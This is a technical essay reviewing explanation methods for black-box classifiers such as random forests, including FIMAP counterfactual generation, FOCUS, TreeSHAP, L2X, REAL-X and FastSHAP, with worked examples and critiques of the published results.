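With two features, an analyst can choose by hand which changes to send to the black box. A census record may have eight features and a small image has hundreds of pixels, so she needs a method that proposes the changes. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues (2021) built FIMAP, which takes an input and outputs a small change meant to flip its predicted class. They tested it on random forests of 200 trees that they had trained. *EMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) had already described the same method, with some results that the 2021 paper leaves out.

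### Two networks trained in turn

FIMAP uses two neural networks. The surrogate $s$ imitates the forest, and a second network, the generator $g$, outputs a change for each input. Let $y_n$ be the forest's hard label for the input $x_n$, either 1 or 0, and let $s(x_n)$ be the surrogate's probability for class 1. Both versions of the paper print the surrogate's training loss as

$$-\sum_n y_n\log s(x_n).$$

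This is only the first of the two terms of cross-entropy. The full two-class loss is

$$-\sum_n\Big[y_n\log s(x_n)+(1-y_n)\log\big(1-s(x_n)\big)\Big].$$

Chapman-Rounds and colleagues write that they used standard cross-entropy with a softmax output, so their code almost certainly included both terms.

They then freeze the surrogate's weights and train the generator through it. The changed input $x_n+g(x_n)$ goes into the surrogate, and backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss through the frozen network into the generator's weights. The target is the opposite of the forest's label:

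$$\sum_n\Big\{-(1-y_n)\log s\big(x_n+g(x_n)\big)-y_n\log\big[1-s\big(x_n+g(x_n)\big)\big]+\lambda\,\lVert g(x_n)\rVert\Big\}.$$

The last term penalizes the length of the change, with weight $\lambda$. The printed version again lacks the term for inputs labelled 1. Taken literally, it would not train the generator to change those inputs, yet in the experiments the generator turns 8s into 3s as well as 3s into 8s.

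The method takes only recorded labels from the forest. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues designed it for an analyst who has a file of past predictions but can't send new queries.

In the 2019 version, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues report that they first used the surrogate's input gradient as the direction of change, but the direction shifted when they retrained the surrogate, particularly near the forest's decision boundary. The constructed example shows the same indeterminacy. They therefore trained a second network, a heavily penalised generator, which smoothed out much of the instability. On images of digits, the changes from two separate runs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means that two changes point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. They give no such figure for the raw gradients, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Two runs can also agree on a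 direction that is wrong for the forest.

### The size penalty

Without the penalty, the generator could flip the surrogate's prediction with a change of any length, and cross-entropy would keep falling as the input moved further past the boundary. If the surrogate's boundary is roughly flat near the input, the penalty also favors a change perpendicular to it, because moving sideways adds length without bringing the input any closer to the other class.

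How far past the boundary it goes depends on the surrogate's steepness. Take the one-feature surrogate $\sigma(kx)$ and an input at $x=-1$, which the black box labels 0. The shortest change that flips the label has length 1. The generator instead looks for the $p$ that minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(k(x+p)\big)+\lambda p .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma\big(k(x+p)\big)=1-\lambda/k$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $k=1$, the surrogate's probability has to reach 0.9, which happens at $x\approx 2.2$, so the change has length 3.2. With $k=10$, the change stops at $x\approx 0.46$ and has length 1.46. Both surrogates match the same black box perfectly, but one "smallest" change is more than twice as long as the other. A larger penalty shortens both changes, but if $\lambda$ exceeds $k/2$, the change stops before the boundary and doesn't flip the prediction.

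### Categorical features

A generator can change a numeric feature by adding a number to it, such as 2.7 to someone's weekly hours. This doesn't work for categories such as "married", so for a categorical feature the generator outputs a probability $\pi_k$ for each category $k$ and draws the new category at random. The draw blocks backpropagation because a small change in the probabilities either leaves the drawn category unchanged or switches it to another one.

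Jang, Gu and Poole introduced Gumbel-Softmax sampling in 2016 to get round this problem. If one adds an independent random number $\gamma_k=-\log(-\log U_k)$ to each $\log\pi_k$, with $U_k$ uniform between 0 and 1, then the category with the largest sum is an exact draw from the probabilities. All the randomness is now in the $\gamma_k$, which don't depend on the generator's weights. Only the step of picking the largest sum still jumps, and a softmax smooths it:

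$$v_k=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_k+\gamma_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\pi_j+\gamma_j)/\tau\big)} .$$

Suppose "married" has probability 0.7 and "single" 0.3, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 1.2. The sums are −0.257 and −0.004, so "single" is drawn. With the temperature $\tau$ at 1, the formula gives 0.44 for "married" and 0.56 for "single". With $\tau$ at 0.1, it gives 0.07 and 0.93, which are closer to 0 and 1.

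During training, the surrogate therefore receives inputs that describe people as 44% married. No such inputs occur in the data, and the forest never labelled any, so the surrogate's outputs for them are extrapolation.

The length penalty doesn't apply to categories, so the generator instead incurs a fixed penalty $\eta$ for each category it changes. On the census data, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues set $\eta=2.0$ and $\lambda=0.1$, with the numerical features scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Changing one category therefore adds the same penalty as moving a person's age by 20 standard deviations. They needed $\eta$ to be much larger than $\lambda$ because the generator otherwise changed so many categories that its output was uninformative. But the ratio affects whether an explanation includes age or race, and an analyst who picked another ratio could get a different explanation of the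 same decision.

### Agreement and speed

The two versions use four datasets between them. The half-moons data consist of 10,000 points in two interlocking crescents. The "offset blob", which appears only in the 2019 text, has a straight boundary with a patch of one class placed inside the other's region. The digits are images of handwritten 3s and 8s. The census data describe people by three numerical and five categorical features, and the forest predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 a year.

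| Data | Surrogate's agreement with the forest | "Adversarial accuracy" | Mean cosine similarity with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.981 | 0.977 | 0.936 |
| Offset blob | 0.935 | 0.921 | 0.688 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 0.983 | 0.975 | none given |
| Census income | 0.882 | 0.853 | none given |

The comparison with LIME reverses the sign of each change, because a LIME explanation points away from the boundary. On the half-moons data, a similarity of 0.936 corresponds to an angle of about 21 degrees. The similarity rises to 0.964 when Chapman-Rounds and colleagues drop the 10% of points with the shortest changes, so the dropped points must have averaged only about 0.68. These points lie along the decision boundary, where a small difference between applicants decides the outcome and people have most reason to ask for an explanation.

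The surrogate and LIME are both approximations, but LIME queries the forest directly, so their agreement is some evidence that the surrogate's directions aren't just artifacts of the surrogate. However, LIME fits a straight line to a curved or stepped boundary, and *ABLE* (2025) describes such local methods as often unstable and unfaithful even close to the input. On the offset blob, LIME's explanations followed the general trend and missed the patch, while the surrogate-based changes there were partly wrong but very short. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues treat the shortness as a useful warning that the forest's prediction is uncertain. But it only indicates that the input is close to the boundary, and a forest can also be wrong far from its boundary. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so even a perfect match with LIME wouldn't show that a change is long enough to change the forest's prediction.

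The paper claims a speed advantage of five orders of magnitude "once constant overheads are taken into account". LIME took 214 seconds to explain 2,000 half-moons points, or 0.107 seconds each. FIMAP took 53.5 seconds to train and then 0.0132 seconds to explain all 2,000. It was about 16,000 times faster than LIME excluding training, which is four orders of magnitude, and four times faster including it. The two methods break even at 500 explanations, and FIMAP is ten times faster at 5,000.

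The reduction in queries may matter more than the reduction in running time. LIME queries the black box thousands of times for each explanation, so explaining 2,000 points takes millions of queries, whereas the surrogate learned from 8,000 labels.

### The flip test

A counterfactual has to change the answer of the model it is supposed to explain. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) gives a standard measure, validity:

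$$\frac{\big|\{c\in C: f(c)\neq f(x)\}\big|}{k},$$

where $C$ is the set of distinct counterfactuals for an input $x$, $k$ is the number generated, and $f$ is the model's prediction. For FIMAP, $f$ should be the forest. The test costs one query per changed input.

Chapman-Rounds and colleagues don't say whether their adversarial accuracy figures were measured on the surrogate or the forest, so the figures may not be results of this test. They introduce each figure as the generator's score after training on the opposite labels, which suggests they measured the surrogate. They also add that two changed digits "also flip the classification of the unseen Random Forest", which they would have had little reason to mention if the scores came from the forest. The direct evidence that the changes flip the forest's classifications is a handful of individual examples. Neither version's main text gives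 an overall flip rate for the forest, and the 2021 text describes its appendix as a study of how the method highlights regions of interest.

If the figures do refer to the surrogate, one can use them to estimate the forest's flip rate. On the census data, 85.3% of the changes flip the surrogate's prediction, and the surrogate disagrees with the forest on 11.8% of ordinary test records. If they disagreed equally often on changed records, the forest's flip rate would be at least 73.5%. The same subtraction gives about 96% for the half-moons and the digits. But disagreement is probably more common on changed records, because the penalty keeps them near the surrogate's boundary, where a mismatch between the two models' boundaries has the most effect.

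Many counterfactual changes found on one model can fail on another. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran two counterfactual methods that need access to a model's internals on a well-tuned neural network, then tested the resulting changes on seven classifiers, including a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier and boosted trees. On census income data, an average of 69% of the changes worked for each method. On three smaller datasets, the averages ranged from 38% to 54%. A surrogate like FIMAP's should do better because, unlike this network, it is trained on the predictions of the classifier it explains, but FIMAP's published figures don't show how much better.

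### Race, sex and years of education

The 2021 paper lists three changed census records. One describes a 36-year-old Black man who does repair work and whom the forest classifies as earning below $50,000. When the generator changes his race to White, the forest's classification changes. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues conclude that changing his race was "sufficient to flip the classification", but the generator also made him 4.5 years older and added 2.7 hours to his working week. Changing only his race and querying the forest again would test whether race alone is enough. If the classification flips, this is direct evidence that the forest treats two otherwise identical people differently by race, and no surrogate is needed to support it. If it doesn't, the change in age or hours contributed to the original change in classification.

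A second record describes a 32-year-old White woman who works in sales. The generator changes her sex to male and raises her age to 39.8, but it also cuts her education from 9 years to 5.0, and her predicted income goes up. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues suggest that correlations between features explain the change in education and call for further work. The cut could come from a surrogate that splits credit among correlated features, as in the constructed example, or from the forest itself. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) illustrates a forest whose prediction flips when someone works more hours and flips back when the hours rise further. Restoring the 9 years of education and querying the forest again would show whether the cut was needed. Four features changed in this record, so 14 further queries would cover every other combination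 of old and new values.

The last record gives reason to doubt the table. A White male manager of 31 moves into sales, and his class changes to below $50,000. His changed record is nearly the same as the woman's: both are now married White men in sales with private employers, aged 39.7 and 39.8, with 5.3 and 5.0 years of education and 41.8 and 42.0 working hours. Yet the table gives them opposite classes and attributes both classes to the forest. A forest can separate two records only if some of its thresholds lie between them. The census records these features in whole numbers, and tree-growing programs usually put thresholds halfway between recorded values, so very few thresholds could fall in such narrow gaps. The forest's vote may have been almost tied, or the table may list the class that each change was meant to produce. The accompanying text has at least one mistake, because it says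 the people in the first two examples remain White and male, which is true of the 2019 table but not this one.

The surrogate and the forest agree on 88.2% of the 5,711 people in the test set and differ on about 670. The classes are balanced, so guessing would reach only 50% agreement, and the surrogate has clearly learned a good deal about the forest's behavior. An analyst could use the surrogate to search the dataset for people whose outcome might depend on race or sex, then run those cases through the forest. The analyst would need the forest's prediction before telling someone that a different race would have changed her result.

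The penalties also affect which features the generator changes. For the 2021 examples, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues discouraged it from changing more than one category at a time, and race, sex and occupation each change alone. In the 2019 table, a woman's marital status, occupation, race and sex all change in a single example.

### Opening the trees

An analyst with access to the forest can build a differentiable version from its thresholds, without training. *FOCUS* (Lucic and Haned, 2019) replaces every split with a sigmoid, the logistic curve $\sigma$ of the constructed example. If a tree asks whether an income $x$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$, the soft version gives the "yes" branch the weight $\sigma\big(\kappa(x-\theta)\big)$ and the "no" branch the rest, where $\kappa$ sets the steepness. The weight of a leaf is the product of the weights along its path, and the tree's output is the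 weighted sum over its leaves. A softmax then turns the combined output of the trees into class probabilities. As the sigmoids and the softmax become steeper, the soft version converges to the original forest.

As with the steep surrogate in the constructed example, the gradient away from the thresholds disappears as the match improves. The search therefore needs an imperfect copy, and Lucic and Haned deal with the imperfection by keeping the original in the loss. For an input $x$ with class $y$, they look for a changed input $\bar x$ that minimises

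$$\mathbb{1}\big[\text{the forest still answers } y \text{ at } \bar x\big]\cdot\widetilde M(y\mid\bar x)+\beta\,d(x,\bar x).$$

Here $\widetilde M$ is the soft version's probability for the originally predicted class, $d$ is the distance from the original input, and $\beta$ is the weight on that distance. The bracket equals 1 until the real forest's prediction changes and 0 afterwards, so the search first crosses the forest's decision boundary and then reduces the distance. An input counts as a result only if it changes the real forest's prediction.

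In 42 combinations of dataset, tree model and distance measure, Lucic and Haned found a valid counterfactual for every test input, although the soft version's agreement with the original model fell as low as 70%. FIMAP's surrogate agreed with its forest on 98% of the half-moons points, but its changes were not tested on the forest, so it is unknown how many of them flip the forest's prediction. Lucic and Haned's perfect score calls for caution because they chose the settings that gave a flip for every input, removed all categorical features, and ran up to 1,000 optimisation steps for each search.

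A rough direction is enough when one can query the forest after every step. Without that check, even knowing the trees doesn't guarantee a change that flips the forest's prediction. Feature Tweaking, an older method, finds the smallest change that alters one tree's vote and offers the best of these changes as a counterfactual. If 80 of 100 trees reject an applicant, changing a single vote can leave 79 against her. *CONFEX* (2025) reports a validity of 52% for this method. Exact solvers also need no gradient. They take the trees' thresholds as constraints and find the closest input that the ensemble classifies differently. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares such solvers on ten datasets.

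Even a verified counterfactual is only one of several possible explanations. For one loan applicant, Lucic and Haned found that using one distance measure raised the share of accounts with a balance, while using another lowered it, and both changes flipped the forest's prediction. Reading a change as an attribution, as FIMAP does, is therefore risky, because two equally valid changes can give the same feature opposite signs.

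TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee described in 2018, computes attributions directly from the trees. It gives the exact Shapley values of the ensemble's score without sampling feature orders, because each leaf depends only on the few features along its path. For example, a leaf might require low income and high debts, where a rejected applicant meets both conditions and an average applicant meets neither. When features are switched one at a time from the average values to hers, the leaf adds its score only when the second of these two features is switched. Each feature is second in half of all orders, so each gets half the score. Adding these shares over all leaves gives the Shapley values. The running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, whereas brute force takes time exponential in the number of features. The 2018 algorithm handles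 a missing feature by following both branches of any split on it and weighting them by how many training examples took each, rather than by using the values of a single average applicant.

TreeSHAP explains the forest's score but doesn't identify what would flip the decision. Still, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues had trained their own forests, so they could have used TreeSHAP to test their attributions against exact values, whereas LIME provides only estimates.

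### Querying the forest during the search

When the trees can't be inspected but the forest can be queried, several recent methods query it during the search. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (Doyle-Finch and Freitas, 2025) breeds and selects candidate changes without using gradients. In tests on three types of black box and five datasets, an extended validity objective substantially raised the share of valid results. *ACE* (2025) still uses a surrogate, but it guides the search around one input with a Gaussian process instead of a neural network. A Gaussian process is a smooth statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty.

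DensityFlow, by Tan and colleagues, is the method closest to FIMAP. It also trains a generator through a neural surrogate, but it adds an extra class of random noise to the surrogate's training data so that the surrogate also learns which regions contain few real records. A penalty then steers the generator's changes away from those regions. After the main training, DensityFlow sends the changed inputs to the black boxes, retunes the surrogate on their outputs and continues training the generator. Its surrogate is therefore trained on the kind of inputs the generator produces, whereas FIMAP's surrogate has to extrapolate to them.

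Tan and colleagues report flip rates on the seven classifiers, averaged over all of them, with and without the retuning:

| Data | With retuning | Without retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.901 | 0.767 |
| Blood donation | 0.662 | 0.531 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.729 | 0.698 |
| Credit risk (HELOC) | 0.757 | 0.734 |

The gains are substantial on the first two datasets, but on the last two they are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The comparison also somewhat overstates how much retuning would help FIMAP, because DensityFlow's surrogate learns first from the dataset's own labels and uses the black boxes' predictions only once retuning starts, whereas FIMAP's learns from the forest's predictions throughout. Each change also has to work on seven different classifiers, which is harder than flipping one forest's prediction, and the averages don't show the results for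 the forest alone. Even after retuning, about a third of the proposed changes on the blood-donation data failed, so each change would still have to be checked by querying the black box before anyone acted on it.

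## Surrogates trained on partly hidden inputs

An analyst can check a counterfactual with a single query, but many attribution methods require the black box's output when some features are absent, which no query supplies directly. Computing a Shapley value for income, for example, requires the rejection score of an applicant whose age and debts are known, both with and without her income. The lender's forest can't produce the score without income, because every split on income requires a number. TreeSHAP avoids this problem, but it requires access to the trees.

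The common workaround is to fill in each hidden input with a value such as zero, the average, or another randomly chosen applicant's value. The last option, splicing, may combine a 19-year-old's age with someone else's thirty years of work experience. The lender did not train the forest on such people, so the forest's scores for them may be arbitrary.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often splicing produces wrong explanations on a task with a known answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In an ordinary point, all 20 features were noisy readings of one underlying value, either 0 or 1. In the outliers, 1% of the points, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree ensemble for finding unusual points, separated the two groups perfectly, so a correct explanation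 of an outlier should give the five largest Shapley values to the first five features. With splicing, about a quarter of the explanations failed this test when there was little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Splicing a 0 point with a 1 point can produce a mixture that the forest flags as an outlier even though both originals were ordinary. The error rate was far lower when Frye and colleagues replaced the hidden features with values consistent with the visible ones, which they could do because they had defined the distribution themselves.

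### What a masked surrogate learns

The distribution of real data is unknown, but a surrogate can learn the averages we would compute from it. The analyst queries the black box once on a complete input and records the soft label. She then hides a random set of features by replacing them with a marker that never occurs as a real value, and trains the surrogate to predict the recorded label from the remaining features. She can repeat this with any number of different hidden sets without querying the black box again.

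Let $p_c(x)$ be the black box's probability for class $c$ on the full input, $x_S$ the visible features, and $q_c(x_S)$ the surrogate's output. The loss on one example is $-\sum_c p_c(x)\log q_c(x_S)$. Many inputs share the same visible values, and the surrogate has to give all of them the same output. If the analyst draws the mask without regard to the input, their average loss is

$$-\sum_c \mathbb{E}\big[p_c(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]\,\log q_c(x_S).$$

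This is ordinary cross-entropy with an average in place of a single soft label, so it is smallest when

$$q_c(x_S)=\mathbb{E}\big[p_c(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

The ideal masked surrogate outputs the black box's average answer over all inputs that share the visible features.

Consider two features that are each 0 or 1, and a black box that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Share of inputs | Black box's answer |
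|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0 |

Suppose the analyst hides $x_1$ and shows $x_2=1$, and the black box answers 1 for 80% of inputs with $x_2=1$. If the surrogate predicts answer 1 with probability $q$, its average loss is $-0.8\log q-0.2\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q=0.8$. The remaining loss of 0.500 nats is the entropy of the black box's answer given $x_2=1$, since $x_2$ alone doesn't determine that answer. The ideal output is 1 when only $x_1=1$ is visible and 0.5 when both features are hidden.

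Frye and colleagues used squared error, which has the same ideal solution, to test how close a trained surrogate gets to that solution. One black box was a random forest that predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. With so few features, they could compute the lowest possible error, 0.0436. The surrogate's error was 0.0441, compared with 0.0634 for splicing. On three larger datasets, the surrogate's error was 27% to 73% lower than splicing's, but the lowest possible error for those datasets is unknown.

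### Choosing features with L2X

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) presents L2X, a method that uses a masked surrogate to train a second network, the selector, to produce explanations. The selector picks $k$ features of each input as the explanation, and the surrogate predicts the black box's output from those features alone.

The aim is to maximise the mutual information between the selected features and the black box's answer $Y$, which measures how much the features reduce uncertainty about the answer:

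$$I(X_S;Y)=H(Y)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Y\mid X_S)\big].$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the answers, which the selection can't change. $P(Y\mid X_S)$ is the conditional average that an ideal masked surrogate would output, and in practice nobody can compute it. Putting the surrogate's $Q$ in its place can only lower the total, by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between $P$ and $Q$:

$$I(X_S;Y)\;\ge\;H(Y)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(Y\mid X_S)\big].$$

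L2X trains both networks at once to raise the right-hand side. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this objective has its information-theoretic meaning only if the surrogate gives the distribution of the answer conditional on the visible features.

Picking a feature is a jump, like drawing a category in FIMAP, and L2X smooths it in the same way, with Gumbel-softmax sampling. One draw gives every feature a weight, and at the temperature of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used, nearly all the weight usually lands on a single feature. L2X makes $k$ draws and keeps the largest weight that each feature received. Two draws can land on the same feature, so $k$ is an upper limit. The surrogate then receives the masked input $\tilde x$, whose entries are $\tilde x_i=V_ix_i$, where $V_i$ is the weight of feature $i$. The chain rule gives

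$$\frac{\partial \log Q}{\partial V_i}=x_i\,\frac{\partial \log Q}{\partial \tilde x_i},$$

and backpropagation carries this derivative on into the selector's weights. The surrogate's input gradient therefore trains the selector, and users see only the selected features. The black box contributes nothing but its recorded probabilities, so it can be a forest. The formula also shows a drawback of hiding features by multiplication. If a feature's value is zero, the derivative is zero too, because keeping the feature and hiding it produce the same input.

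Once trained, the selector explains an input in one pass. Chen and colleagues tested L2X on neural networks, which let them compare it with gradient methods as well as with LIME and a sampling version of SHAP. They used four synthetic datasets whose relevant features were known. L2X ranked those features better than every other method on two of the datasets and matched the best methods on the other two. It also explained 10,000 inputs in less time than LIME or SHAP, even with its training time included.

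In a test on film reviews averaging 231 words, L2X picked ten words from each review. The black box classified 90% of the reviews correctly, and for over 90% of them it assigned the same label to the ten words as to the full text. People hired online who read only the ten words agreed with the black box on 84.4% of a sample of 500 reviews. On images of 3s and 8s, the black box assigned its original label 95.8% of the time when given only four of the 49 patches. Chen and colleagues report these rates only for L2X, so it isn't clear whether LIME would have picked better words.

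### The selection as a code

Because the selector and the surrogate train together, the selector can learn to encode the answer in its choice of features. Suppose an input consists of four fair coin flips, each recorded as −1 or 1, and the black box outputs 1 exactly when the first two differ. The selector may keep only one flip. No single flip carries any information about the answer, so a surrogate that relied on the flip's value could do no better than predict a probability of 0.5, with a loss of $\log 2\approx 0.693$. But the selector receives all four flips and can compute the answer. It can keep the third flip whenever the answer is 1 and the fourth whenever the answer is 0. The surrogate can then predict the answer from the kept flip's position alone. It matches the black box on every input and its loss falls to zero, but the explanations contain only flips that don't affect the black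 box's output.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that encoding the answer in the choice of features is optimal for a family of methods. If the input fixes the answer and there are at least as many features as classes, then at its optimum a jointly trained method that penalises the number of features keeps at most one, so better training makes the problem worse. A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, far more than are needed to encode ten digits by selecting a single pixel, and 306,936 pairs of pixels, enough to encode finely graded probabilities.

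A selector can also fail more subtly, by omitting features that determine which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector can reveal the troponin result without selecting it, by keeping the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others. Jethani and colleagues built three synthetic datasets with such a switching feature. The feature mattered for every input, but L2X selected it for only 24%, 31% and 62% of inputs in the respective datasets.

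The derivation of the ideal masked surrogate assumed a mask drawn independently of the input, and joint training violates this assumption. Jethani and colleagues restore it in their method, REAL-X. They train the surrogate on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half, and the selector's choices never affect the surrogate's weights. In the coin example, such a surrogate outputs 0.5 for the third flip alone, so the code does not reduce the loss. If the selector may keep two flips, the only way to reduce the loss is to keep the first two. An analyst can finish training the surrogate before starting on the selector. By default, REAL-X updates both in the same loop, and the two schedules scored about equally well.

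REAL-X keeps or hides each feature outright, so it needs another way to get a gradient for the selector. Trying out selections and making the successful ones more likely requires no derivative of the surrogate, but it gives noisy gradient estimates. REAL-X reduces the noise with REBAR, which also uses smoothed selections and differentiates the surrogate.

To measure leakage in existing methods, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate judge, EVAL-X, on random masks. They compared REAL-X with L2X, with another joint method called INVASE, and with BASE-X, a jointly trained version of REAL-X that served as a control. The results for handwritten digits were:

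| Method | Accuracy with its own surrogate | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

L2X kept a single pixel here, and its 11.4% accuracy is close to guessing among ten digits. Jethani and colleagues had chosen the smallest number of features that kept accuracy within 5% of a network given the whole image, a rule that favours settings in which a method leaks. For the 95.8% reported on 3s and 8s, by contrast, Chen and colleagues gave the four patches to the original black box, which couldn't have learned a code because it had never been trained with the selector. But it had never been trained on mostly blank images either, so its predictions might not reflect the information in the patches.

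EVAL-X is trained in the same way as REAL-X's own surrogate, which could bias the comparison towards REAL-X. To check for this on the synthetic data, Jethani and colleagues trained 2,048 separate models, one for each possible set of visible features, and REAL-X still came first on all three datasets. They also asked two radiologists to rank the methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible parts were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57. This shows that REAL-X's selections make medical sense, but a classifier can rely on something medically irrelevant, such as a hospital's label in the corner, and a faithful explanation would then rank badly. The networks also appear to have learned the datasets' own labels rather than a classifier's outputs, which limits what the experiments show about explaining a black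 box. The experiments did not include LIME or SHAP.

Random masks don't stop every kind of favourable selection. Suppose the black box returns the majority of three fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. If a surrogate trained on random masks sees only one flip, and that flip is 1, it gives 1 a probability of 0.75. The selector can always keep a flip that agrees with the majority, so the surrogate favours the correct answer for every input. If the selector had to choose which flip to keep before seeing the results, accuracy would be only 75%. Each selected flip supports the black box's answer, but one flip reveals less about that answer than 100% accuracy suggests.

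### Shapley values in one pass

A selector only says which features to keep, whereas Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network that outputs a Shapley value for every feature. They first train a masked surrogate on random masks. Let $s$ be a mask with 1 for each visible feature and 0 for each hidden one, and let $v(s)$ be the surrogate's probability for the class to be explained. The explaining network $\phi_\theta$ then minimises

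$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(v(s)-v(\mathbf 0)-s^{\top}\phi_\theta(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

The term $s^{\top}\phi_\theta(x)$ adds up the attributions of the visible features, so the loss is high when this sum is far from the change in output. Masks with $k$ of the $d$ features visible have total probability proportional to $1/(k(d-k))$, which favours very small and very large sets. The attributions must also sum to $v(\mathbf 1)-v(\mathbf 0)$, the output with every feature visible minus the output with every feature hidden. FastSHAP can enforce this by spreading any discrepancy equally over the features. With these weights and this constraint, exact Shapley values minimise the loss.

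The table with two features shows this on a small scale. For the input (1, 1), the ideal surrogate outputs 0.5 with nothing visible, 1 with $x_1$ visible, 0.8 with $x_2$ visible, and 1 with both. Revealing $x_1$ alone raises the output by 0.5, and revealing $x_2$ alone raises it by 0.3. These changes total 0.8, but the attributions must sum to 0.5, so each is reduced by half the excess, or 0.15, leaving 0.35 for $x_1$ and 0.15 for $x_2$. Direct calculation gives the same value for $x_1$, which adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, an average of 0.35.

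Training requires the derivative of this loss with respect to the explaining network's weights, and $v(s)$ enters the loss only as a number. Neither the black box nor the surrogate has to be differentiable with respect to its input, so both can be tree ensembles. FastSHAP needs its surrogate only to handle hidden features, whereas in L2X the gradient has to pass through the surrogate to reach the selector. A neural surrogate still has one practical advantage in FastSHAP, because its Shapley values change continuously with the input and a neural explainer can approximate continuous functions more easily than functions with jumps.

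This also makes FastSHAP less sensitive to small errors in the surrogate. Each Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs, so if the surrogate's output is within 0.01 of the true conditional average for every mask, each Shapley value is within 0.02 of its true value. The small ripple that shifted the gradient by as much as 10 in the constructed example could shift a Shapley value by at most 0.02.

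Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on four tabular datasets. For two of them, census income and company bankruptcies, the black box was a boosted tree ensemble. On three of the datasets, KernelSHAP, the usual sampling method, needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and the best sampling method needed between 200 and 500. In all but one comparison, they measured accuracy against Shapley values computed from the same surrogate. Those comparisons show that the explaining network learned the surrogate's Shapley values, but not how closely the surrogate's averages matched those of the trees.

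Exact values were infeasible to compute for images, so the FastSHAP paper instead measured average accuracy as the regions each method ranked highest were progressively hidden, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, FastSHAP scored 0.42, against 0.54 for KernelSHAP with the same surrogate and 0.55 for integrated gradients. KernelSHAP did better on the reverse test, which reveals the highest-ranked regions first and where higher is better, scoring 0.86 to FastSHAP's 0.78. Both tests measured accuracy using a model trained on masked images, much like the surrogate itself.

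FastSHAP explained 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 0.04 minutes, while KernelSHAP, which uses sampling, took 460 minutes with the surrogate. Training took 694 minutes for FastSHAP and 362 for the KernelSHAP version, so FastSHAP saves time overall only after about 720 images, or about 125 on Imagenette, a second image dataset. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) classes FastSHAP as an "amortized" estimator, which spreads its training time over many explanations.

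### The model or the data

For the input (1, 1), $x_2$ received 0.15 even though the black box doesn't use it. In the earlier constructed example, credit for an irrelevant feature was an error that more queries could remove. Here the surrogate is perfect, and $x_2$ gets credit because it carries information about $x_1$. If the two features always agreed, each would get 0.25. With splicing, $x_1$ is drawn independently of $x_2$, so the average answer stays at 0.5 when $x_2$ becomes visible. $x_1$ then gets the full 0.5 and $x_2$ gets nothing. Researchers call the spliced version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the other version "conditional", "observational" or "on-manifold".

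Frye and colleagues argue for the conditional version because splicing creates impossible inputs and because spliced values can hide a model's use of a feature. They trained a network to predict income from census data, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on any change in output when they switched a person's sex. The two networks agreed on 98.5% of people and were equally accurate, but the spliced Shapley value for sex dropped to zero in the second, while the conditional values were similar for both. Anders and colleagues' bank hid its use of gender in much the same way. This can't happen with conditional values, because two black boxes that agree on all real inputs have the same conditional averages.

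But if these values can't distinguish two black boxes that work differently, they probably don't explain how either one works. For the LSD forest, Frye and colleagues retrained a separate forest on every subset of the ten features and computed Shapley values from the gains in accuracy. These Shapley values closely matched the conditional values of the original forest. Frye and colleagues count the match in favour of conditional values, since it shows which features predict the outcome. But the match also suggests that a different forest of similar accuracy would have received nearly the same explanation. In the same experiment, the TreeSHAP variant that follows both branches roughly matched the spliced values, so it isn't a quick way to compute the conditional ones.

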